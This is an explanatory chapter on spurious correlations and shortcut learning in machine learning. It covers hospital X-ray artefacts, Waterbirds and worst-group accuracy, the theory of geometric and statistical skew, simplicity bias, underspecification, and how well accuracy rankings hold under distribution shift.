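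The drain example shows that whether a correlation is spurious depends on the model's purpose, because the purpose determines which patients the model will face. A triage model faces untreated patients, and among them the association between drain and disease disappears. The same cue would work well for counting how many collapsed lungs a hospital treated last year. From here on, a spurious correlation means an association that helps prediction in the training data but does not hold where the model will be used. This is the stability definition, applied to the environment the model is intended for and ignoring changes in how common the answer is. It is practical because a developer can test it with data from the intended setting. The causal definition is still useful for explaining where an association comes from and what might break it.

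### Overfitting, noise, confounding and leakage

An ordinary test set exposes overfitting, such as the memorising described earlier, but it doesn't expose reliance on a spurious cue, because the cue is present in both the training set and the test set and relying on it raises the test score. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, demonstrated this by recompressing the photographs in ImageNet. They assigned each class one of 22 combinations of JPEG compression settings and varied how often the photographs followed the assignment. As the link between class and settings grew stronger, accuracy rose on test photographs with the same link and fell on the original test photographs.

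Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained six networks to classify faces as male or female from photographs in which hair colour was linked to gender. Average accuracy was 99.1% on test faces with the same link and 28.3% when the link changed. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the networks were relying on hair colour. Accuracy fell much less on unfamiliar hair colours, from 97.9% to 87.8% when networks that had seen only black and blond hair were tested on brown and grey.

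Statisticians also call a correlation spurious when it arises by chance in a small sample. Bell and Wang give the example of an apparent link between the moon's phase and air quality that disappears in a new sample. In machine learning, relying on such a correlation is overfitting, and the correlation disappears on the test set because that is a new sample. Rare noise, such as an occasional wrong label or blurred image, is a separate problem. It makes some answers wrong or hard to predict, but if it occurs at random, it gives the model no cue to exploit.

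Confounding can produce spurious correlations. A confounder is a third variable that affects both the cue and the answer, as the moon's phase affects both moonlight and tides. As this example shows, a confounded association need not be spurious in the working sense. Selection can create associations too. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, horror will look like a sign of quality.

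Leakage means that the input contains a trace of the answer that will be missing in real use. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) tests whether models can recognise sarcasm from an image and its caption together. A simple classifier that saw only the captions reached 99.6% accuracy. People on social media had written the sarcastic captions and AI models had written the others, so the writing style gave away the answer. This link came from how the dataset was assembled, unlike the link between cows and grass, which exists in the world. The researchers also added misleading surface cues, such as hashtags, to captions that were not sarcastic. Human judges found that 94% of the edits they checked left the correct answer unchanged, but the edits changed many of the answers given by four vision-language models.

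### Hospitals and X-ray artefacts

The best-known medical case is an example of confounding. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

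Much of the higher figure came from telling the hospitals apart. When the researchers scored the same network on one hospital at a time, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set. Another network could identify the source hospital of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in slightly different positions at different hospitals.

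To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When the disease was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals. When it was roughly ten times as common at one of them, the network scored higher on new patients from the same mix, but not in Indiana. The evidence from Indiana is imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but the drop within each original hospital does not depend on those images.

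Early COVID-19 detectors had an even more extreme version of this problem. Developers often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated this set-up with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from published articles and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The resulting models did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

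They then checked which image features the models used. X-rays carry a marker that shows the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between the sources. Swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image shifted each prediction towards the label of the image the new marker came from, more than swapping random patches of the same size did. The researchers also tested whether concept shift could explain the gap, since the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some infected patients have normal X-rays. The gap remained when they counted only patients with visible signs of the disease as positive.

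Testing at another hospital does not reveal every such cue. The models also used the patient's position in the frame, which differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues therefore concluded that even some of the remaining accuracy in Spain came from shortcuts. A cue can stay predictive at one new hospital and fail at the next, which limits the stability definition in practice.

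Better data collection helps with some artefacts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers built to detect particular shortcuts, and found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset. It found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals, but these may still contain other shortcuts. Models that DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Spanish data also did badly on data from elsewhere. The positive images in the Spanish data came from one of the three curated datasets, though the negative images came from a separate collection.

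### Surnames, cameras and robots

Spurious cues also affect language models. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied models that infer facts about a person from a surname. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers trained small language models on descriptions of half of these people and varied ρ.

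As ρ rose, the models' false statements became harder to detect. Some methods that rely on low confidence, or on signs of error in the model's internal activations, worked well at ρ = 0, but most failed at ρ = 0.9. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective. Larger models did no better, although the models tested ranged only from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

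This case is awkward for the stability definition. If new people follow the same rule with ρ = 0.9, guessing from the surname will be right at least nine times out of ten. Guessing is still a fault in a system people consult for facts about a particular person, because it presents a statistical tendency as knowledge. The purpose definition covers this fault directly, while the working definition covers it only for uses in which the pattern breaks, such as questions about people who are exceptions.

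Wang and colleagues also tested larger models, including GPT-5, using general factual questions instead of surnames. They measured how often the subject of the question and the subject of the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Models were more confident when the two often appeared together, but this alone is weak evidence because the models may also know more about such subjects. Two open models provided stronger evidence: every detection method became worse at separating their true answers from their false ones as the subjects appeared together more often.

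Vision encoders, the networks that turn images into numerical descriptions for other programs to use, register traces of the camera and of image processing that people cannot see. To find the origin of this sensitivity, Stojnić and colleagues examined about 40 million captioned web images that included camera data. Camera settings varied with subject; photographs of football, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The researchers then trained encoders on three sets of 6.4 million images with weaker, natural and stronger links between subject and camera settings. The encoder trained on the strongest links was the worst at recognising subjects, and its matching of photographs by subject was the most disrupted by the type of camera. Yet the same sensitivity partly explains why some encoders are good at detecting AI-generated images, so a trace that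 is spurious for one task can be valid evidence for another.

Robots can follow a visual cue instead of their instructions. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) studied models that control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. In the simulated training demonstrations, each of two tasks with bowls had its own camera angle. The model π0 completed 70% of trials when the instruction and camera angle were paired as in training. When the researchers swapped the camera angles, it completed none, and in 99% of trials it attempted the task that had been paired with the angle.

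A model can fail crossed trials without following the cue. SmolVLA, a smaller model trained on the same demonstrations, saw its success rate fall from 62% to 10% but never attempted the wrong task. On a physical robot, the researchers linked the instruction to place a cup on the left or right with the cup's colour and a blue towel in the background. When they reversed these links, SmolVLA followed the instruction successfully in 47.5% of trials and the cue in 27.5%. A version built on an older vision-language model followed the cue every time. Both versions learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone do not determine whether a model will rely on a spurious cue.

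## Why training picks up spurious cues

In some tasks, a model must use a spurious cue to get the best possible score on the training distribution, so ordinary training rewards using it. In others, the true features are enough for a perfect score, but models rely on the cue anyway, which is harder to explain.

### When the cue gives the best score

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting birds from photographs onto new backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it so that waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds mostly on land. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird.

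In a simplified version of the task, waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. Some birds are blurred or partly hidden, so the bird's visible features indicate the right kind in only 90% of images. In this version, the two cues are also independent given the label, so a waterbird's features indicate the wrong kind equally often on water and on land.

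Now suppose the background is water but the bird looks like a landbird. The relative frequencies of the two possibilities are

waterbird: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095
landbird: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

so the bird is a waterbird in about 68% of such images. The same result follows from log-odds, a scale on which the evidence from independent cues adds up. The background contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94 and the bird features contribute ln(0.90/0.10) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in the other direction. The most accurate rule therefore follows the background whenever the two conflict, which amounts to ignoring the bird.

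| Rule | Overall accuracy | Matching images | Mismatched images | Overall, if the background matches in only 5% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 95% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Follow the bird | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

On an ordinary test set, the background rule would score five points higher. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, proved that a model with the lowest possible average error on the training distribution can be nearly perfect there and still fail when the only change is how often the cue accompanies each label. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proved a trade-off between reliance on the cue and test loss, so using the cue can improve performance on the training distribution.

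The result depends on the bird features being less reliable than the background. If the bird features were right in 99% of images, their log-odds would be ln 99 ≈ 4.60 and the best rule would follow the bird. Real photographs vary in clarity, so the best rule may follow the bird in sharp images and the background in blurred ones.

### Worst-group accuracy

Overall accuracy hides the difference between the two rules because mismatched images are rare. Worst-group accuracy shows it. The developer divides the test set into groups, here the four combinations of bird and background, measures accuracy in each, and reports the lowest:

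worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of (accuracy on group g).

Worst-group accuracy is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the bird rule, the reverse of their order by overall accuracy. It also sets a floor on overall accuracy under subpopulation shift, because overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies and no new mix of the same groups can push it below the lowest of them.

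To use the measure, someone must know which cue to group by, and its estimates for the smallest groups are imprecise. If 5% of the images in a 10,000-image test set are mismatched, the two mismatched groups have about 250 images each, and a measured accuracy of 60% in one of them has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained standard networks on the full Waterbirds data and on the CelebA and MultiNLI datasets. The CelebA task is to predict whether a celebrity has blond hair, which is rare among the men in the data. The MultiNLI task is to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions.

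| Dataset | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the training images, the same networks were at least 99.9% accurate in every group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land, and a network could fit those 56 without learning anything that worked on new images of that kind.

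A worst-group accuracy of 60% means that the network did not classify birds by background alone. But it could have done much better, since a bird's shape and plumage are normally enough to identify it. The log-odds calculation does not explain this failure, because it assumed that the bird features were unreliable.

### Geometric skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, investigated why models rely on a cue in tasks that look too easy to fail. They considered only tasks that meet five conditions:

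- The true features determine the label perfectly.
- The true features have the same distribution in training and deployment.
- The cue is independent of the true features given the label.
- The cue has only two values in training.
- The model receives the cue and the true features as separate inputs.

Each condition removes a known reason for failure.

Consider a linear classifier, which computes

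score = a × (bird feature) + b ×

and answers "waterbird" if the score is positive. Code waterbirds and water as +1, and landbirds and land as −1. Many choices of the weights a and b classify every training image correctly. Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With the usual losses, it gradually approaches one particular solution, the max-margin classifier. This has the smallest weights, measured by a² + b², that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

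Let a be the classifier's weight on the bird feature and b its weight on the background. If the bird feature is always exactly +1 or −1, a margin of at least 1 requires a + b ≥ 1 for a waterbird on water and a − b ≥ 1 for a waterbird on land. The smallest weights that satisfy both are a = 1 and b = 0. The max-margin classifier therefore ignores the background, however strong the correlation, as long as the training set contains some mismatched images.

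Real birds are not all equally easy to recognise, and this changes the result. Suppose that the hardest bird on a matching background has a feature of strength 0.2, while the hardest one on a mismatched background has strength 1. A classifier that uses only the bird needs a = 5 to give the hardest bird a score of 1. One that also uses the background must satisfy

0.2a + b ≥ 1 and a − b ≥ 1,

and a ≈ 1.67 with b ≈ 0.67 is enough. The overall size of the weights, √(a² + b²), is then 1.8 instead of 5, so this is the max-margin classifier. It is right about every training image. But it will be wrong about any bird with a feature weaker than 0.4 if someone swaps the background.

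It is realistic to expect the hardest birds on matching backgrounds, because a large group is likely to contain more unusual cases than a small one. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate two classes of images grew with the number of training images, both for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A classifier can therefore fit the few mismatched images with small weights and use the cue for the rest. They call this difference in required weights geometric skew. If r is the size of the weights needed to fit only the mismatched images, divided by the size needed to fit all of them without the cue, they proved that

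1 − 2√r ≤ b ≤ 1/r − 1.

As the correlation strengthens, the mismatched group shrinks, so r approaches 0 and the lower limit on b approaches 1. Reversing the cue then changes a score by about 2, which is enough to flip the answer for an image with a score of 1. When the groups are the same size, r is close to 1 and b must be close to 0.

Researchers added an artificial two-valued cue to images of digits and trained a linear classifier to separate 0–4 from 5–9. When they reversed the cue at test time, accuracy fell steadily as the cue's correlation with the class in training rose. A ResNet, a common type of image network, lost at least 10% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 when a coloured line in the images stopped indicating the class.

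Another of their experiments had no obvious spurious correlation. Most of the training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, but the tint was unrelated to the animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20% when every test photograph had the green tint. They traced the drop to a correlation that people would not notice, between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels.

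### Statistical skew

Gradient descent may take a very long time to reach the max-margin classifier. In the earlier case where the bird feature is always +1 or −1, the final background weight should be 0. But all images have the same loss at the start, so for every 1 that the first update adds to the bird weight, it adds 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 to the background weight.

Later updates remove this background weight very slowly. If the loss on an image is e to the power of minus its score on the correct side, the background weight stops growing when the matching and mismatched images affect it equally:

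0.95 × e^−(a + b) = 0.05 × e^−(a − b), which gives b = ½ ln 19 ≈ 1.47.

The bird weight continues to grow, but only roughly as the logarithm of the training time, because the loss on every image is now small and so are the updates. The ratio b/a is about 0.24 after 1,000 units of training time and 0.11 after a million, so training a thousand times longer only roughly halves the relative influence of the background.

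Nagarajan and colleagues call this statistical skew. They proved that the cue's relative influence falls in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and that it falls more slowly when the correlation is stronger. By this stage the classifier in the example gets all four kinds of image right, but the weight remaining on the background can cause errors if that cue is stronger in deployment than in training. At a background-to-bird weight ratio of 0.24, a background about four times as strong as in training would override the bird.

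In practice, the two skews usually occur together. To separate them, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one with the cue matching the label and one with the cue opposing it. This balanced dataset has neither skew. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the opposing ones ten to one. Exact copies leave the max-margin classifier unchanged because they add no new points to separate, so any extra reliance on the cue had to come from statistical skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced dataset were more vulnerable to changes in the cue on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

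The theorems cover linear classifiers on easy tasks. In that setting, the two skews seem to fully explain why a classifier relies on the cue, since a classifier trained without either skew does not rely on it. Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks on realistic tasks to fail in other ways too.

### Simplicity bias

A network may also learn the background more easily than the bird, because large areas of blue or green are enough to recognise the background, while waterbirds come in many shapes. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules, and researchers have often credited it with preventing overfitting. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether it also makes networks ignore useful features.

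They measured the simplicity of a feature by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. One cut separates the two classes on a simple feature, while on a complex one the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so the boundary needs four or six cuts. Their synthetic examples had one simple feature and 49 complex ones, each of which determined the label perfectly.

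To find out which features the trained networks used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all 49 complex features at once made no difference, nor did shuffling all 249 in another version. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

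The researchers found the same pattern in images. They joined handwritten 0s to photographs of cars, and handwritten 1s to photographs of trucks. Four well-known image networks learned to classify the combined images by the digit alone, although one of them was 95.4% accurate when trained only on the photographs.

The networks preferred the simple feature even when relying on it lowered their test accuracy. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature only 95% reliable and left the complex ones perfectly reliable. The networks reached about 95% test accuracy, and shuffling the simple feature again reduced them to chance. Relying on the cue lowered accuracy by about five points here, whereas it maximises accuracy in the Waterbirds calculation. A developer who saw only the 95% score could not tell that 100% was possible.

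These datasets make the contrast between simple and complex unusually clean. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used partly artificial data because they had no general definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues conjecture that their findings extend to other data.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a small network trained on a label that depends on whether two inputs are equal, which is the true feature. Neither input is informative alone, so the network must combine them. A third input is a spurious cue that the network can use directly. They proved that the weight on the cue grows exponentially fast early in training. Once the network is confident about the examples where the cue matches the label, those examples contribute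 almost nothing to further updates, and the network hardly learns the true feature. As the number of inputs increases, accuracy approaches 100% where the cue matches the label and 0% where it does not, even with enough data to learn the true feature if the cue were absent.

The proof requires mismatched examples to become vanishingly rare. In simulations where they were common enough, the network eventually learned the true feature and classified both groups perfectly. It also kept the cue in a separate set of neurons.

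Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict how much data a network needs before it switches. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible:

total length = bits to describe the rule + N × bits per example to correct its errors,

where N is the number of training examples. A simple rule with errors is shorter for small N and a complex accurate one is shorter for large N. Suppose that describing a bird takes 2,000 more bits than describing a background. Correcting a background rule that is right 95% of the time takes about 0.29 bits per image, so a perfect bird rule becomes the shorter description after about 7,000 images. If the background were right 99% of the time, it would take about 25,000.

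Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with an unreliable colour cue, and the networks did shift from colour to shape as the training set grew. When they added watermarks that were highly predictive but took many examples to learn, the networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and on the watermarks once they had more. Across all their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data can therefore reduce reliance on a simple cue but increase reliance on a complicated one. The images were again partly artificial, and the theory treats features as separate alternatives, whereas the networks shifted gradually and could use two at once.

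### The effect of model size

Modern networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example, including the exceptions to a spurious cue. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) varied the size of models while weighting the training examples so that each group counted equally. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, and the largest ones fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, where the models were simple classifiers trained on features from an existing network, the best small model reached 73.4%, and models large enough to fit all the training data reached at most 57.6%. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

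They argue that large models tend towards solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. In the worked example with 10,000 training images, the background rule misclassifies 500 and the bird rule misclassifies 1,000. A model that can memorise the exceptions fits the data perfectly with either rule, but has half as many to memorise if it uses the background. Giving the mismatched images more weight doesn't help a large model, because it has almost no loss on them once it has memorised them. A small model cannot memorise 500 images, so the extra weight forces it to find a rule that works for them.

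Simulations supported this account. Larger models had lower worst-group accuracy only when the matching examples were a large enough majority and the cue was informative enough compared with the true features. When the groups were equal in size, or when noise replaced the cue, a large model had the best worst-group accuracy.

Larger models had lower worst-group accuracy only under weighted training. With ordinary training, small and large models both did poorly on the worst group. The 2019 experiments show why preventing memorisation is not enough by itself. When Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues applied a strong penalty on large weights, the ordinary Waterbirds network could no longer fit every training image, and errors on the few mismatched images added the least to its training loss. Its average accuracy stayed high at 95.7%, but its worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%.

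Newer models show a similar split between average and worst-group results. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 public models trained on images paired with text. Model size was the best predictor of overall performance (correlation 0.68) but had almost no correlation with performance on images with several spurious cues at once (0.05). When only size differed, larger models averaged 2.6% higher accuracy on ImageNet but 4.2% lower worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a test of spurious cues. The size and curation of the training data predicted robustness better than model size did. Larger models are not necessarily worse under other kinds of distribution shift, and the 2020 paper cites evidence that size improves robustness to some of them.

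### Underspecification

Even together, these tendencies may not determine whether a model relies on the cue. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the ordinary test set but behave differently elsewhere. They contrast this with cases like the worked example, where a model needs the cue to get the best score, so every successful training run should produce the same defect. In an underspecified task, some of the top-scoring models rely on the cue and others don't, and neither the training objective nor the test score distinguishes them.

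To detect this, they trained the same design repeatedly on the same data and changed only the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. They then applied stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. A stress test can compare accuracy between groups, as worst-group accuracy does, measure accuracy on shifted data, or change a detail of an input that should not affect the answer and check whether it does.

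One of their cases used 50 copies of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The copies that did slightly better on the ordinary test were not reliably better on the corrupted images. The variation between copies depended on the stress test, though, and on images with altered brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

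The researchers also studied a spurious cue, the association between gender and profession. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, from scratch with five seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The stress test used sentences whose wording was enough to tell whether "he" or "she" referred to a person named by profession or to someone else. For each model, the researchers measured how much the pronoun's gender changed the model's answer for each profession, and correlated this with the share of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. It was almost unrelated to test accuracy, so high accuracy did not depend on the stereotype. Models that shared a pretraining seed had similar correlations, so part of the difference arose before fine-tuning.

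These results support the earlier premise that models with the same score can depend on different cues, some of which fail in deployment. The differences appeared between models with the same design and data. Accuracy on the tumour images from a new hospital also varies by seed. The premise does not require most models to fail, and the experiments do not show that they do. D'Amour and colleagues chose stress tests that target known weaknesses, and the wide spread between copies includes some that did better than average.

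They also compared models with nearly identical test accuracies, so test accuracy could predict little about how the models would differ. They then repeated the ImageNet experiment with a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. Its copies still varied, but averaged 86.2% on the ordinary test and 55.5% on the pixelated images. The more accurate design had the higher average on all five stress tests for which they reported results for both designs.

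## Do more accurate models stay ahead when the data shift?

In the ImageNet comparison by D'Amour and colleagues, the design with the higher test accuracy also did better on every stress test. Researchers have found the same pattern across thousands of models, and it is the main defense of relying on test accuracy. Its proponents accept that scores fall when the data shift, but argue that the ranking of the models usually stays the same. If so, a buyer can choose between models by test accuracy, and a developer who raises it will usually raise accuracy in deployment too.

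### A second ImageNet test set

Researchers had compared models on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested the models on new images, which they collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years, gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions, and kept 10,000 images. They also collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10.

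Every model did worse on the new images. The typical loss on ImageNet was 11 to 14 percentage points, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress in the field. The order of the models hardly changed, though. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third, while the model that had been fourth came first, also with 72.2%. AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and ranked 64th both times. A straight line summarises the ImageNet results:

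new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

A one-point lead on the old images corresponded to a lead of about 1.11 points on the new ones. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding lead was 1.69 points.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the scores fell because the new images were slightly harder. They could recover almost the original scores by keeping only the easiest of the candidate images. Chance in the choice of 10,000 images accounts for about one point at most. The slope suggests that reuse of the old test set was not the cause either, although developers had spent years adjusting their models to score well on it. Later models had more opportunity to benefit from this, so their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on the new images, but it grew.

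Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the extra difficulty to a measurement problem. Researchers judge how clear an image is by the share of workers who agree that it shows a given object. With only a few workers per image, some images seem clearer than they are by luck. Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. Small differences in how researchers select images can therefore change models' accuracy a great deal while leaving their ranking almost intact.

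### The straight line

Miller and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds for larger shifts. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple methods such as logistic regression to the leading image networks of the time. For each shift, they trained many models on the same distribution, measured each model's accuracy on ordinary and shifted test data, and plotted one against the other.

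The points lie closest to a straight line after a rescaling called the probit. The probit of an accuracy, written Φ⁻¹, is the number z for which a standard normal variable falls below z with that probability. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of about 1, and 97.7% has a probit of about 2. The rescaling stretches the ends of the range. Going from 98% to 99%, which halves the number of errors, covers about eleven times as much of the probit scale as going from 50% to 51%. Accuracy on the line means that, for models trained on the same data,

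Φ⁻¹(accuracy under Q) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(accuracy under P) + offset.

Suppose the slope for a new clinic is 0.8 and the offset is −0.3. A model with 95% test accuracy has a probit of 1.645. Its probit at the clinic is 0.8 × 1.645 − 0.3 = 1.016, which corresponds to 84.5% accuracy. A model with 93% test accuracy gets 81.1% there.

R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the fitted line accounts for, so an R² of 1 means a perfect fit.

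| Training data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the test set by Recht and colleagues | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with the same classes but images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
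| Camera-trap photographs of wildlife, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| The same photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The satellite and camera-trap data come from WILDS, so the pattern is not limited to artificial changes or careful copies of old test sets. When Miller and colleagues varied model size, training length or the amount of training data, the models moved along the line.

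A high R² doesn't guarantee that two models with similar accuracy will keep their order when the data shift. The models in these plots differ widely in accuracy, so a line can fit the whole range almost perfectly even if models with similar scores swap ranks. The linear trend is therefore compatible with the results on underspecification, where copies of one network with almost identical test scores performed differently in stress tests.

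### Why the points might form a line

The distance bounds described earlier allow almost any relationship between the two accuracies, so Miller and colleagues looked for a simple case in which a line must appear. Each input is a list of d numbers. The inputs of the two classes form round clouds centred on μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has

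Φ⁻¹(accuracy under P) = θ·μ / (σ|θ|),

where |θ| is the length of θ. Now let the shift multiply the distance between the clouds by α and their standard deviation by γ, and also move the centres by an amount β in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new values gives

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under Q) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy under P) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ/|θ|).

The first part is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second part depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction. It nearly vanishes in high dimensions because two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular there, and θ·Δ/|θ| is typically around 1/√d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions.

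The derivation also assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models learned, so the line should not hold when that assumption is false. If the shift runs along a cue that only some models use, such as the background of a photograph, θ·Δ is large for models that use the cue and small for those that ignore it. Models with equal test accuracy then differ in accuracy on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues note that an adversary who knows the models can choose such a direction.

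Accuracies can also stop following a line if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, as the theory predicts. But real images are far more complicated than two round clouds, and nobody has a general rule for predicting which shifts will produce a line.

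### Rank, level and effective robustness

Suppose the slope at a second clinic is 0.6 and the offset is −0.8. The model with 95% test accuracy now gets 57.4%, and the one with 93% gets 53.4%. The same model is more accurate at both clinics, but it might be useful at the first and is little better than tossing a coin at the second, a difference that can't be predicted from the test scores.

To find the slope and offset, someone has to test several models on labelled cases from the clinic. A buyer who has such cases can simply test the chosen model on them. The line is useful for predicting the accuracy of models that nobody has tested there yet. At the first clinic, for example, a new version with 97% test accuracy should get about 88.6%, provided its developer trained it on the same data. Miller and colleagues also suggest that when one shift produces a line, similar shifts probably will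 too. This is a reason to trust the ranking of models under a similar shift, but it doesn't give the new slope.

The line also gives researchers a baseline for judging attempts to make models more robust. Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020, is how far a model lies above it:

effective robustness = accuracy under Q − accuracy under Q that the line gives for the model's accuracy under P.

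If a model with 95% test accuracy gets 88% at the first clinic, where the line predicts 84.5%, its effective robustness is 3.5 points. The version with 97% test accuracy does slightly better at the clinic, but its effective robustness is zero because its accuracy there is only what the line predicts.

Few models are much more accurate on shifted data than the line predicts from their accuracy on the original data. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work in which many techniques meant to improve robustness did no better than ordinary training when tested on ImageNet-V2 and the satellite images. In their own experiments, pretraining on other data gave mixed results. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned were more accurate on the satellite images and on CIFAR-10.2, but stayed on the original line. On the camera-trap photographs, pretrained networks followed a different line. One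 conjecture is that ImageNet contains a greater variety of viewpoints than the camera traps do, which would help with a camera at a new angle but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 with no further training also left the line, and their accuracies on the old and new CIFAR-10 images were closer together than it predicts.

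High effective robustness isn't always desirable. Miller and colleagues point out that a model can rise above the line by guessing at random on some inputs. If the 95% model tosses a coin for half of the X-rays, its test accuracy falls to 72.5% and its accuracy at the first clinic falls to about 67.3%. A model on the line with 72.5% test accuracy would have only 57.1% accuracy at that clinic, so this much worse model has an effective robustness of about 10 points. Researchers therefore need to report both accuracies alongside effective robustness.

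### When the relation weakens or reverses

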